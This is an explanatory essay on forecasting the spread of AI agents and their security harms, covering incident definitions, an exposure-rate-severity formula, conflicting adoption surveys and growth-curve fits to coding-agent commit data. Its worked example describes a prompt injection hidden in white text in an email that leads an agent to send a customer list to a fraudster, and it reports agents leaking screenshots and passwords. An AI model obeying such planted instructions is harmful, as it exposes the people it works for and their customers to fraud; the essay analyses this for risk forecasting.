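# Forecasting the spread of AI agents, and whether early security incidents predict later harm

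## What is being forecast: use, incidents or harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools (running code, sending messages, changing files) over several steps with little human input. Companies are taking up agents quickly. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey cited in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026), 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with them. Some agents have already caused security incidents. Agents exposed more than 13,000 private screenshots from about 300 organizations with no attacker involved, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*, and a coding agent sent a company's passwords to an outside service over three weeks, according to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* (2026). The forecasting question is how much harm agents will do in two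 years, or in five.

A forecaster could predict use, incidents or harm, and the three can follow quite different trends. A forecast could be right about the growth in use, and even the number of incidents, and still be far off on the harm.

### One email, from flaw to loss

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Staufer and colleagues use four tests to decide which systems enter their index, without adopting a single definition. A system must do most of a task on its own, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have write access to a computer, and handle loosely worded requests across related tasks. Write access matters most for security because it lets an agent do damage directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output.

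Suppose a wholesaler connects an agent to its shared inbox. The agent sorts incoming mail, looks up orders in the customer database and sends replies. An email arrives that looks like an ordinary delivery query, but it contains an instruction below the signature, in white text on a white background, to find the customer list and send it to an outside address.

This is a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It works because current language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The model receives the wholesaler's standing orders and the stranger's email as one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

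A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has, so the wholesaler had one before the email came. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen definitions of the term, most of which describe a weakness that someone might exploit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes such a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot. Testers extracted sensitive user information by sending it an email containing malicious instructions. The security company Field Effect reported that the flaw scored 9.3 on a standard ten-point scale, which rates how bad a flaw could be rather than any loss it has caused. Field Effect also reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and that there was no evidence of real attackers using it.

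The wholesaler's agent may ignore the hidden line, in which case probably nobody ever learns of the attack. If it writes the message, a clerk may happen to see it in the outbox and delete it in time. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but that someone caught or that had no consequence. If the message goes out, a fraudster may send fake invoices to everyone on the list, and customers may pay them before anyone notices. The customers' loss is the harm, and its size, say €20,000, is the severity.

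Definitions of "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes both events that did harm and near misses. The study leaves out attacks by outsiders, but its definition fits them equally well. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, accepts near misses, but its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) says an event usually does not qualify if a built-in safeguard stopped it as designed. Computer security uses the term most broadly. One definition in NIST's glossary covers any occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardizes a system's information, or that violates security policy, even if no harm results.

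Whether the wholesaler has had an incident therefore depends on who is counting:

| At the wholesaler | Wei and Heim | OECD | AI Incident Database | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flaw exists, but no malicious email has come | no | no | no | no |
| The agent writes the message and its built-in filter blocks it | yes | no | usually no | yes |
| The agent writes the message and a clerk happens to delete it | yes | no | yes | yes |
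| The list goes out and customers pay fake invoices | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Four wholesalers, one in each row, would count as one, two or three incidents, depending on the definition. Real cases raise the same problem. In an older exercise on 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, coders found that 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they could not tell for the other 44. The number of harmful events in that set could therefore be anywhere from 41 to 85.

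An incident here means an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. This broad sense is more useful for forecasting because the attempted theft that the clerk caught by luck is evidence of the same flaw as a successful theft would have been, and excluding it would waste scarce information.

### Exposure, rate and severity

We also need to know how much the wholesaler, and everyone else, uses the agent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur. In practice, this means an amount of use in which something could go wrong, such as agent-hours, machines connected or miles driven. An agent that reads only mail from colleagues adds hours of use but hardly any opportunity for this attack, so emails from strangers would be a better unit than hours if they were counted. Agents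 themselves are also hard to count. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes a single agent from a system of several coordinated ones, and a survey could record such a system as one agent or as twenty.

Dividing incidents by exposure gives the incident rate. The three factors then multiply:

*expected harm = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × average severity*

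Insurers have long priced risk using expected losses, which the Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for insurance mathematicians, writes as the number of exposure units times frequency times severity. In *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, Nilsson (2004) divides road safety into the same three factors, calling them exposure, risk and consequence. The formula always holds for past data. If *E* is exposure, *N* the number of incidents and *H* the total harm, then *H* = *E* × (*N*/*E*) × (*H*/*N*), because *E* and *N* cancel. The formula is useful because different kinds of evidence bear on each factor.

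Take some invented numbers. In the first year, firms run office agents for 2 million hours. There are 10 incidents per million hours, and the average incident costs €20,000:

2 × 10 × €20,000 = €400,000

Three years later use has grown fivefold, to 10 million hours. Developers have improved the agents, so the rate has halved to 5 per million hours. Severity is the same:

10 × 5 × €20,000 = €1,000,000

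Harm has grown 2.5 times, and incidents have risen from 20 to 50, although the software became safer. A newspaper could accurately report either that agent incidents have more than doubled or that agents are half as risky as they were.

Mengesha and colleagues studied a similar real case, involving chatbots rather than agents. They examined conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. They estimated that these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while bad responses rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses thus grew about 1.7 times, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate doesn't measure how severe the bad responses were, so it covers only the first two factors. The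 inputs are rough because the calculation applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When the researchers allowed for that uncertainty, their model gave 59% to use growing while the rate of bad responses fell and 10% to the rate rising, and the rest was inconclusive.

One easy way to misuse the formula is to change the meaning of "incident" partway through. Suppose 30 of the 50 incidents in the later year were near misses that cost nothing. The €1,000,000 of harm is then €20,000 per incident, or €50,000 per harmful incident. Either figure works with its own count, but multiplying all 50 incidents by €50,000 gives €2.5 million, which is 2.5 times the actual harm. Actuaries know this problem. In *Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin (2016) define severity as the average loss per claim, so that 7,500 claims and $18.75 million of losses give $2,500, and they advise deciding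 in advance whether to include claims that closed without payment.

The other mistake is to forecast each factor separately and multiply the averages when the factors tend to move together. For example, there might be two equally likely futures with the same incident rate. In one, use and severity stay at today's levels. In the other, use grows ninefold and severity triples, because firms that trust agents enough to run many of them also give them more important work. Average use is then five times today's level and average severity is double, so multiplying them gives ten times today's harm. But harm is unchanged in one future and 27 times today's level in the other, so average harm is actually 14 times today's level.

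### Borrowing from earlier cases

Agents have a short history, so a forecaster will want to draw on older cases. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new case is compared, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set. If ten earlier kinds of software had early security incidents, and three of them later caused very large losses within five years, the base rate would be 30%. (These numbers are invented too.) That is a reasonable starting point, which the forecaster can adjust for the ways agents differ from earlier software.

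Nearly all of the difficulty lies in choosing the reference class, because the arithmetic is simple. Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs them. According to David C, SQL injection first appeared in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. Forecasters who class prompt injection as another "injection flaw" will tend to predict a decade of serious breaches followed by a decline.

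David C accepts only the first part of that forecast, that a similar wave of breaches may well come if developers build agents carelessly. A later decline is more doubtful, because engineers fixed SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, and language models have no such distinction to enforce. So SQL injection can be a fair guide to how incidents begin but a poor one to how they end. This reasoning seems right to me, but it is based on how the models are designed, and we don't yet have a record of outcomes to confirm it.

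### More incidents, a higher rate, worse incidents

People who cite early incidents as a warning may mean that there will be more incidents, that incidents will become more frequent for a given amount of use, or that each incident will do more damage. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, since in the invented example above only the first came true.

To predict a rise in the number of incidents, a forecaster mainly needs adoption figures. The number rises whenever use grows faster than the rate of incidents per use falls. If use grows fivefold, the rate has to fall by more than 80% before the number of incidents drops. Early incidents add little to this forecast beyond showing that the rate is not zero.

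Predicting a higher incident rate requires incident counts and exposure from at least two dates, with the same definition and equally diligent reporting each time. It also requires a reason to expect the trend to continue, since early incidents can just as well lower the rate by prompting repairs. In air travel, the standard example, deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the AI Incident Database credits this partly to the industry's habit of studying its accidents.

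Deliberate attacks make the rate harder to measure. When Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks, they could not classify the trend, because attackers do not disclose their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Nobody at the wholesaler knows how many poisoned emails the agent has ignored. Incidents per agent-hour could double either because the agent got worse at resisting such emails or because criminals sent twice as many.

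A forecast of worse incidents should be based on what agents have permission to do. If the wholesaler lets its agent pay invoices of up to €50,000, the hidden line in the email works as often as before, but it can now make the agent move money. David C makes the general point that once a model controls tools, a prompt injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. Twenty earlier thefts of customer lists would have given the wholesaler a fair idea of how often the trick succeeds, but almost no idea of how much it would cost after the change.

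## How widely are AI agents used, and why do the measures disagree?

Forecasters need a count of agent-hours to calculate incidents per agent-hour, but no national statistics office publishes one. They usually substitute the share of firms, workers or software projects that use agents, or AI of any kind. These adoption figures for 2025 and 2026 range from about 1% to 86%, mostly because researchers counted different things. Forecasters can therefore reconcile the figures, but can't convert them into agent-hours.

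### What firms report

The best-known figures on agents come from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,719 people about their organizations between May 4 and June 8, 2026. The survey defined agents as systems built on foundation models that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents at organizations with revenues of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organization was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%.

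The growth at large organizations came mostly from those that already had agents. The share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%, while many others moved from trials to wider use. Even that wider use is patchy, since no more than 12% of all respondents reported agents at scale in any single function, such as IT or marketing. The survey also relies on each respondent's own idea of "scaling", and most respondents were senior. Of those who used AI in their own jobs, 72% were executives or senior managers, who may know the company's plans better than its daily practice.

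Official surveys give much lower figures, even though they count AI of any kind. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. The share was just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026, close to what firms had predicted (TechInformed, 2026). By August, it ranged from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* (Poleg, 2026).

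The Census series has a break because the question changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It now asks about AI used in "any business function". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to draft emails would have answered no to the old question but would answer yes to the new one. The Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use under the old wording rose by 3.9 percentage points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level a little under 10%. By the end of December, under the new wording, it was about 18%.

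Joining the two series makes AI use appear to have nearly doubled in three months, a rise of eight percentage points. At the old pace, real growth would have accounted for about one of those points. The new wording raised reported use by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers use AI in the office and not on the production line. The last readings under the old wording had suggested a decline. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that employment-weighted use had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%.

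Few official figures cover AI agents specifically. The clearest come from *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT. It surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and found that 16% used AI. Of those, 7% used agentic AI, or about 1% of all firms. The 7% is based on roughly 45 firms among about 645 AI users in the sample, and the survey predates most of the growth in agents. Interviewers also spoke to the person responsible for technology at each firm, who may not know which tools employees have adopted on their own.

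Newer official surveys don't measure the use of agents separately. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, found in June 2026 that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI, but its list of technologies doesn't include agents. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) has a category for "virtual agents or chat bots", which 28% of AI-using firms chose in the second quarter of 2026, but this includes any firm with a simple customer-service chatbot.

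### Traces in software projects

Coding agents often leave traces in software projects, so researchers can look for signs of their use without relying on self-reports. A project on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, may contain a file of instructions for an agent, with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. A commit (a saved change to the code) may list an agent as co-author. Agents also tend to work on branches (separate copies of the code) with recognizable names.

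In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) compiled nearly 200 such signs for 63 coding tools. They tested the signs by checking about 400 flagged files, 400 commits and 400 pull requests (proposals to merge changes) by hand, and at most 2% of each were clear false alarms. They then searched 128,018 recently active projects with at least 10 stars (a kind of bookmark by other users), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits.

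As of February 21, 2026, 15,467 of the 128,018 projects had agent files or referred to them in their settings. Of the rest, 12,951 had commits by agents, which brings the total to 28,418 projects, or 22.2%.

This is the lower estimate, since many agents leave no visible mark. Among the projects with agent files, only 61% also had visible agent commits, so searching commits alone would have missed about four in ten of them. If it missed the same proportion of projects without agent files, the true number of users among those would be

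12,951 ÷ 0.6103 ≈ 21,220

and the total would be 36,687 projects, or 28.7%. The weak point is the assumption that every project with agent files really uses agents. Some developers may have added a file, tried an agent once and given up. In those cases the commit search missed nothing, and the correction is too large.

In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), the same team applied the same rules to 12,794 projects created after late August 2025 and found agents in 72% to 76% of them. When they reran the search on the older projects in April 2026, the range was 26% to 33%. Agents also did more of the work in the new projects. Among projects with agent files, agents were involved in more than a fifth of commits in 41% of the new projects, compared with 21% of the older ones.

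The gap suggests that agents spread largely through new work. Someone starting a project can choose tools freely, but tools added to an established project have to fit its habits, reviewers and large body of code. The first study found a similar pattern, with agent files in 26% of the youngest projects but only 8% of those more than a decade old. Adoption is rising in older projects too, where the lower estimate went from 22.2% to 26.5% in the roughly six weeks between the two runs.

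The overall share of projects using agents can therefore rise because old projects adopt them or because new projects, which use them more, join the total. Adding the 12,794 new projects to the older ones raises the share from 26% to 31%, even if no old project changes its practice. For the same reason, a survey of established projects or firms will tend to lag behind what people are doing in new ones.

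The 72% to 76% is probably too high as an estimate for all new projects, though, because of the entry rules. Suppose developers start 1,000 projects and use agents in half of them. Agents speed up the work, so 60% of the projects with agents reach 100 commits within seven months, but only 20% of the others do. The sample would then contain 300 projects with agents and 100 without, and the researchers would find agents in 75% of it, although the true share was 50%. (These numbers are invented, but Robbes and colleagues raise the same concern.)

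One pattern in their data fits this explanation. Among the new projects, 72% of the youngest had agent files, against 44% of those about six months old. Part of the difference may reflect a real rise in adoption, which was growing quickly in early 2026. But a project only a few weeks old must have grown very fast to qualify. Many of the new projects are also tools for AI agents, and their developers are not typical.

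Hidden use may also make some estimates too low. The median commit that appeared to be human work added 10 lines of code in the older projects and 29 in the new ones. Robbes and colleagues find it implausible that people became so much more productive, and suspect that many of these commits came from agents whose users had switched off the co-author line. That would mostly affect estimates of how much work agents do, because one visible trace is enough to count a project as a user. So the measured share of new projects with agents is probably too high for new software in general, while the agents' measured share of commits within those projects is probably too low.

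### From 1% to 86%

The highest recent figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of people who had been through its training programme for small businesses. In August 2026, 86% of the 2,473 respondents said they used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Another high figure, 78%, is in Allen's comparison of three US surveys, and comes from a November 2025 survey of business executives by the Atlanta Fed. Here are the main measures together:

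| Source | Sample | Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | 3,500 UK firms | firms using agentic AI | Feb–May 2025 | about 1% |
| U.S. Census Bureau | about 20,000 US firms per round | firms using any AI in the past two weeks | Dec 2025–May 2026 | 17–20% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,035 people at smaller organizations | organizations scaling agents | May–June 2026 | 22% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 595 people at large organizations | organizations scaling agents | May–June 2026 | 40% |
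| Robbes and colleagues | 127,670 older GitHub projects | projects with any trace of a coding agent | April 2026 | 26–33% |
| Robbes and colleagues | 12,794 new GitHub projects | projects with any trace of a coding agent | April 2026 | 72–76% |
| Allen | US business executives | workers whose firm uses any AI | Nov 2025 | 78% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme | businesses using any AI | Aug 2026 | 86% |

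Estimates of AI use depend heavily on whether they count firms equally or weight them by employment. In the US, firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the jobs. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, the rate of AI use would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employment. The 78% in Allen's note is weighted by employment, and the Census Bureau's 17% to 20% is not.

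Comparing weighted and unweighted results from the same survey shows the effect of weighting without any differences in wording. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms in the Census data for November 2025 to January 2026 used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. Weighting therefore explains some of the gap between 18% and 78%, but well under half. Allen suggests that Census respondents may still take the question to be about substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

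Wording matters just as much, because the same survey can support a high or a low adoption figure. Of the Goldman Sachs respondents, 86% used AI, but only about 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the McKinsey survey, 73% of large organizations were at least experimenting with agents, and 40% were scaling them.

Some survey sponsors have an interest in high figures, but the choice of respondents seems to affect the results more than the sponsor does. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. *Canadian firms slow to employ AI agents, survey shows* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported on a survey co-sponsored by Georgian, an investment firm, in which 44% of executives at large and growing Canadian business-software companies said their companies had adopted agentic AI. However, software executives would probably report high adoption whoever paid for the survey, and surveys by organizations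 with nothing to sell can also produce high figures. The New York Fed (2026) found that 51% of manufacturers in its region used AI in August 2026, even though it did not count firms that used AI only to search for information. The figure for service firms was over 60%, according to the summary quoted in Human Progress' *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* (2026).

### Many users, little use

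Even an accurate share of users is a poor measure of how much they use AI. In Allen's comparison, 41% of US workers had used generative AI for work by November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day of the previous week or on a comparable daily basis. In the Atlanta Fed survey, 35% of executives used AI for up to an hour a week and another 29% for one to five hours.

Firms' use of AI also tends to be limited. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of AI-using firms applied it in three or fewer business functions. In Britain, only 10% of the AI-using firms in the ONS survey said they used it extensively. More than 90% of the manufacturers in the New York Fed survey described their investment in AI as minimal to modest. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of executives for the Atlanta and Richmond Feds and calls adoption "widespread but shallow".

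The number of people using AI and the amount each person uses it can also grow at different speeds, and the evidence on this is mixed. Daily use of generative AI at work grew by 32% in the year to November 2025, almost the same rate as use at any frequency, which suggests that the typical user's habits had not changed much. But those figures count people, so they would not show a developer going from one coding agent to ten. McKinsey's Michael Chui reports that companies' use of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. He links the cost to agentic software development and complex reasoning tasks.

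### Which measure comes closest to exposure

A count of firms is a poor measure of exposure because each firm counts once, however much it uses agents. Suppose 200 firms each run agents for 100 hours a month, and a year later 240 firms each run them for 500 hours a month. The number of firms has grown by 20%, but agent-hours have grown sixfold, from 20,000 to 120,000 a month.

Now suppose monthly incidents rose from 10 to 30 over the same year. Incidents per firm would be 2.5 times as high, while incidents per agent-hour would be half as high. A forecaster who looked only at incidents per firm would conclude that agents had become much more dangerous, even though each hour of use had become safer. The error gets worse as adoption matures, because the share of firms using agents can't go above 100% but their hours of use can keep growing.

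Firm counts can also miss users. In Britain, 55% of working people told the ONS that they used AI for work or education, while 35% of firms said they used it. The two groups don't match exactly, but part of the gap may come from employees using tools that their firm doesn't report. An agent connected to a work inbox adds to exposure even if the employee who connected it tells no one.

Counting tokens would be better than counting firms that use agents, because token counts measure the volume of use. But a token total includes chatbots as well as agents, and an agent that rereads a long document uses many tokens without doing anything that could cause damage.

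The number of commits coding agents make is the best public proxy for how much they are used. Unlike the surveys, it measures what agents did. Each commit is a dated change to real code, and researchers can repeat the count under the same rules, as Robbes and colleagues did. The count is too low because some developers hide their use of agents, and it would show a false decline if more began to do so. It also gives a commit to an abandoned experiment the same weight as one to software that banks rely on.

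Nothing similar exists for office agents like the wholesaler's. The closest survey question comes from a poll of small-business workers by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and Ipsos. Half of the workers used AI, but only 6% of those users said they automated workflows with minimal human involvement, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. That is about 3% of all the workers, and some of them may have meant ordinary automation with an AI step.

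Estimating a trend takes more than one measurement. For growth in office agents, a forecaster can use the share of large organizations that McKinsey reports are scaling agents, which rose by a factor of about 1.5 in a year. This share leaves out any growth within organizations that were already scaling agents, so total office agent-hours have probably grown faster.

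## How far ahead can an early adoption curve be extended?

In the McKinsey survey, the share of large organizations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. If it kept growing by the same factor, it would reach 59% in 2027, 88% in 2028 and 130% in 2029. Growth has to slow before then, but two survey results aren't enough to estimate when. The forecaster has to assume a shape for the curve, and more than a few months ahead, that assumption affects the forecast more than the data do.

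### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is the simplest assumption. If *y*₀ is adoption at the start, *r* the growth rate and *t* the time since the start, then adoption is

*y* = *y*₀ × e^(*rt*)

where e is about 2.718. In each period, adoption grows in proportion to its current level. It doubles every 0.693/*r* periods, so at 7% a week it doubles in about ten weeks. Nothing in the formula ever stops it.

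A logistic curve is S-shaped. Growth is nearly exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling, the level at which adoption finally settles. If *K* is the ceiling, then

new adoption per period = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

The bracket is the part of the ceiling still unfilled. When adoption is at 1% of its ceiling, the bracket is 0.99 and the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling it is 0.5, and new adoption per period is at its peak. Solving the equation gives the level at any time:

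*y* = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − *y*₀)/*y*₀) × e^(−*rt*))

The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for new products, separates people who adopt independently from people who copy others:

new adoption per period = (*p* + *q* × *y*/*K*) × (*K* − *y*)

Here *K* − *y* is the number of eventual adopters who have not adopted yet, and *p* is the rate at which they adopt on their own initiative. The strength of imitation is *q*, and its effect grows with the share of eventual adopters who already have the product.

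As an invented example, suppose 1,000 wholesalers will eventually use agents, with *p* = 0.02 and *q* = 0.4 a year. At first they adopt at a rate of 20 a year, all independently. Once 200 have agents, the rate is (0.02 + 0.4 × 0.2) × 800 = 80 wholesalers a year, of whom 16 decide independently and 64 imitate. The rate peaks at 475 adopters, a little before the halfway point. If *p* is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, with *q* as its growth rate. If *q* is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows from then on, so the curve has no S-shape.

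The Bass model counts first adoptions and does not subtract adopters who later give up the product. It is therefore better suited to estimating how many firms have ever used an agent than to estimating market share, which can fall.

### Four forecasts from the same two points

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, marks its commits on GitHub by default, which makes its growth unusually easy to follow. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) quotes a count by Paul Kinlan. In the week of September 29, 2025, Claude Code made about 180,000 of the 27.7 million public commits, or 0.7%. In the week of March 16, 2026, it made 2.6 million of 57.8 million, or 4.5%.

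The two weeks are 24 weeks apart. If growth was exponential, the weekly rate was

*r* = ln(4.5/0.7) / 24 ≈ 0.0775

so the share doubled about every nine weeks. The last week of 2026 begins on December 28, 41 weeks after the second reading. By then the share would be 4.5 × e^(0.0775 × 41), or about 108% of all commits.

To fit a logistic curve, the forecaster first has to choose a ceiling, *K*. On this curve, the ratio *y*/(*K* − *y*), where *y* is the share, grows exponentially at the rate *r*. With a ceiling of 20%, this ratio rose from 0.7/19.3 = 0.036 to 4.5/15.5 = 0.290 in 24 weeks. That is an eightfold rise, so *r* is ln(8)/24, or about 0.087 per week. After another 41 weeks the ratio would be about 10.1, and the share would be 20 × 10.1/11.1, or 18%.

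The same steps with other ceilings give these forecasts:

| Assumed ceiling | Weekly growth rate *r* | Week of May 11 | Week of August 31 | Week of December 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.099 | 6.4% | 9% | 10% |
| 20% | 0.087 | 7.3% | 14% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.079 | 8.2% | 24% | 55% |
| none | 0.078 | 8.4% | 29% | 108% |

All four curves pass exactly through both readings, so we can't use the readings to choose between them. The choice hardly matters eight weeks ahead, when the highest forecast is only 1.3 times the lowest. The highest forecast is about three times the lowest at 24 weeks, and eleven times at 41 weeks.

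More readings would help less than one might expect, because early in a logistic curve the only evidence about the ceiling is a very slight slowdown in growth. If the true *r* is 10% a week and adoption stands at 2%, growth is 9.8% a week with a ceiling of 100% and 9.6% with a ceiling of 50%. A forecaster would have to measure that difference to know whether everyone will adopt or only half. Actual measurements are much rougher. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*, which tracks agents' public work on GitHub, warns that its large estimates can swing by 30% to 40% from one run to the next.

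### What a third reading does

Between the two readings, the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis published a well-known forecast. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, February 5, 2026) reported that Claude Code was making 4% of public GitHub commits and predicted that it would make more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of 2026.

They called this the current trajectory, but it projected slower growth than the exponential curve. Going from 4% to 20% in 47 weeks means doubling about every 20 weeks, less than half the earlier growth rate. They also had two reasons to expect a high ceiling. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, 84% of developers used AI but only 31% used coding agents, so most developers had yet to adopt them. The length of task that agents could finish alone was also doubling every four to seven months,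 which kept adding to the work they could take on. That growth is also a reason to doubt any logistic curve with a fixed ceiling.

Their 4% gives a third reading, which is enough to calculate a ceiling instead of assuming one. The logistic curve through 0.7%, 4% and 4.5% levels off at just under 4.9%, so a forecaster who trusted it would have concluded in March that Claude Code had almost finished growing.

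That ceiling depends almost entirely on the February figure, and an error of one percentage point there can change it sixfold. The figure is a round number and may come from a slightly different count. If the share that week was really 3.5%, the fitted ceiling is 6.3%, but if it was 3%, the ceiling is about 29%.

Marketing researchers Van Den Bulte and Lilien studied this problem in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models* (1997), which examines the Bass model and related models in studies where the ceiling on adoption was unknown. They report that the estimated ceiling is often close to the number of adopters in the latest data. The estimated strength of imitation tends to fall as later data come in, and it tends to be lower where the estimated ceiling is higher.

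The commit figures show the first and last of these. The curve fitted to three points put the ceiling just above the latest reading, and in the table the growth rate falls from 0.099 to 0.079 as the ceiling rises. A change in the growth rate can offset a change in the ceiling. At the start, a fast curve with a low ceiling looks like a slower curve with a high one, so a little noise determines which fits better.

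Forecasters can't correct this bias simply by raising their estimated ceilings, because its direction varies. A later paper, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates* (2002), found that the drift can also go in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the true adoption curve is. Nobody knows that shape until adoption is well advanced, so there is no standard correction.

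### The outcome by late November

With five weeks of 2026 left, SemiAnalysis's forecast looks too high, although the data are poor. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 3.8 million Claude Code commits in the week of November 23 but gives no total for all public commits. If the weekly total was still 57.8 million, as in March, Claude Code's share was 6.6%.

The total number of public commits has almost certainly grown. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU*, monthly public and private commits on GitHub together rose from 1.4 billion in April to 7.4 billion in September, a factor of 5.3. If public commits grew as much, Claude Code's share of them in late November was only 1.2%.

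Amplifying's own figures for Claude Code also disagree. Its *Agent Trends* shows 11.5 million commits for the week to October 25, three times the figure for a month later. At the end of August, Amplifying (2026) credited Claude Code with 77% of 136.1 million units of agent work, or about 105 million. Claude Code's total had reached 188.2 million by November 30, which implies a third weekly figure of about 6.2 million.

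| Claude Code commits per week | Share if the public total is unchanged since March | Share if the public total grew 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million (week of November 23) | 6.6% | 1.2% |
| 6.2 million (average, September to November) | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| 11.5 million (week to October 25) | 19.9% | 3.8% |

Every combination gives a share below 20%, although the highest is only just below. It pairs the highest count with a total that leaves out seven months of growth, so the true share is probably far lower. Four of the six results are also below 9.7%, the value of the most cautious curve in the earlier table for the week of November 23. In the right-hand column the share is lower than it was in March, and none of the three growth curves can fall.

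The 5.3-fold growth figure is itself uncertain. GitHub's annual report gives 34.3 billion commits for the year to September, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. If commits never fell from one month to the next, the monthly figures above add up to at most about 29 billion, so at least one of the published numbers must be wrong or cover something different. Still, both reports describe very rapid growth.

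The forecast would have looked good if it had been measured in pull requests. On November 30, 17.5% of new public pull requests carried Claude Code's mark, and in a sample that ended on November 8 the figure was 20.7%, according to Amplifying's *Claude Code*. Across all of GitHub, all agents together started 17% of pull requests in March and more than 40% in September. Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 22% of established projects in February, but that figure counts projects, not pull requests.

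Commits and pull requests probably diverge because many agent commits carry no visible mark. GitHub attributes the surge in commits to agents, and if Claude Code had marked its part of the surge, its share should have risen. Some developers switch the mark off, and Amplifying notes that squashing several commits into one before merging also removes it. Extending a curve fitted to marked commits therefore forecasts both how much developers use agents and how often they keep the mark.

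### Too high on the share, too low on the volume

People who forecast the total number of commits made the opposite mistake. Earlier in 2026, Claw Times quoted GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, as reporting 275 million commits a week and a pace of 14 billion for the year. Daigle said the year would reach that total if growth stayed linear, and added that it wouldn't. But the 14 billion figure assumes no further growth, since 275 million commits a week for 52 weeks is 14.3 billion. Commits in April, August and September alone totaled 11.7 billion.

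The number of pull requests that agents start is more useful for forecasting harm than their share of all pull requests, because exposure can keep rising while the share stays flat. Agents started about 110 million pull requests in September, roughly six times as many as in March, while their share rose by a factor of about 2.4. A forecaster who used the share to measure exposure would have missed more than half of the growth.

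The volume of commits is also harder to forecast than the share, because it has no natural ceiling. A share can't pass 100%, which rules out the exponential curve by the end of 2026. The number of commits depends on how many agents people choose to run and what the computing costs, and past counts don't reveal a limit for either.

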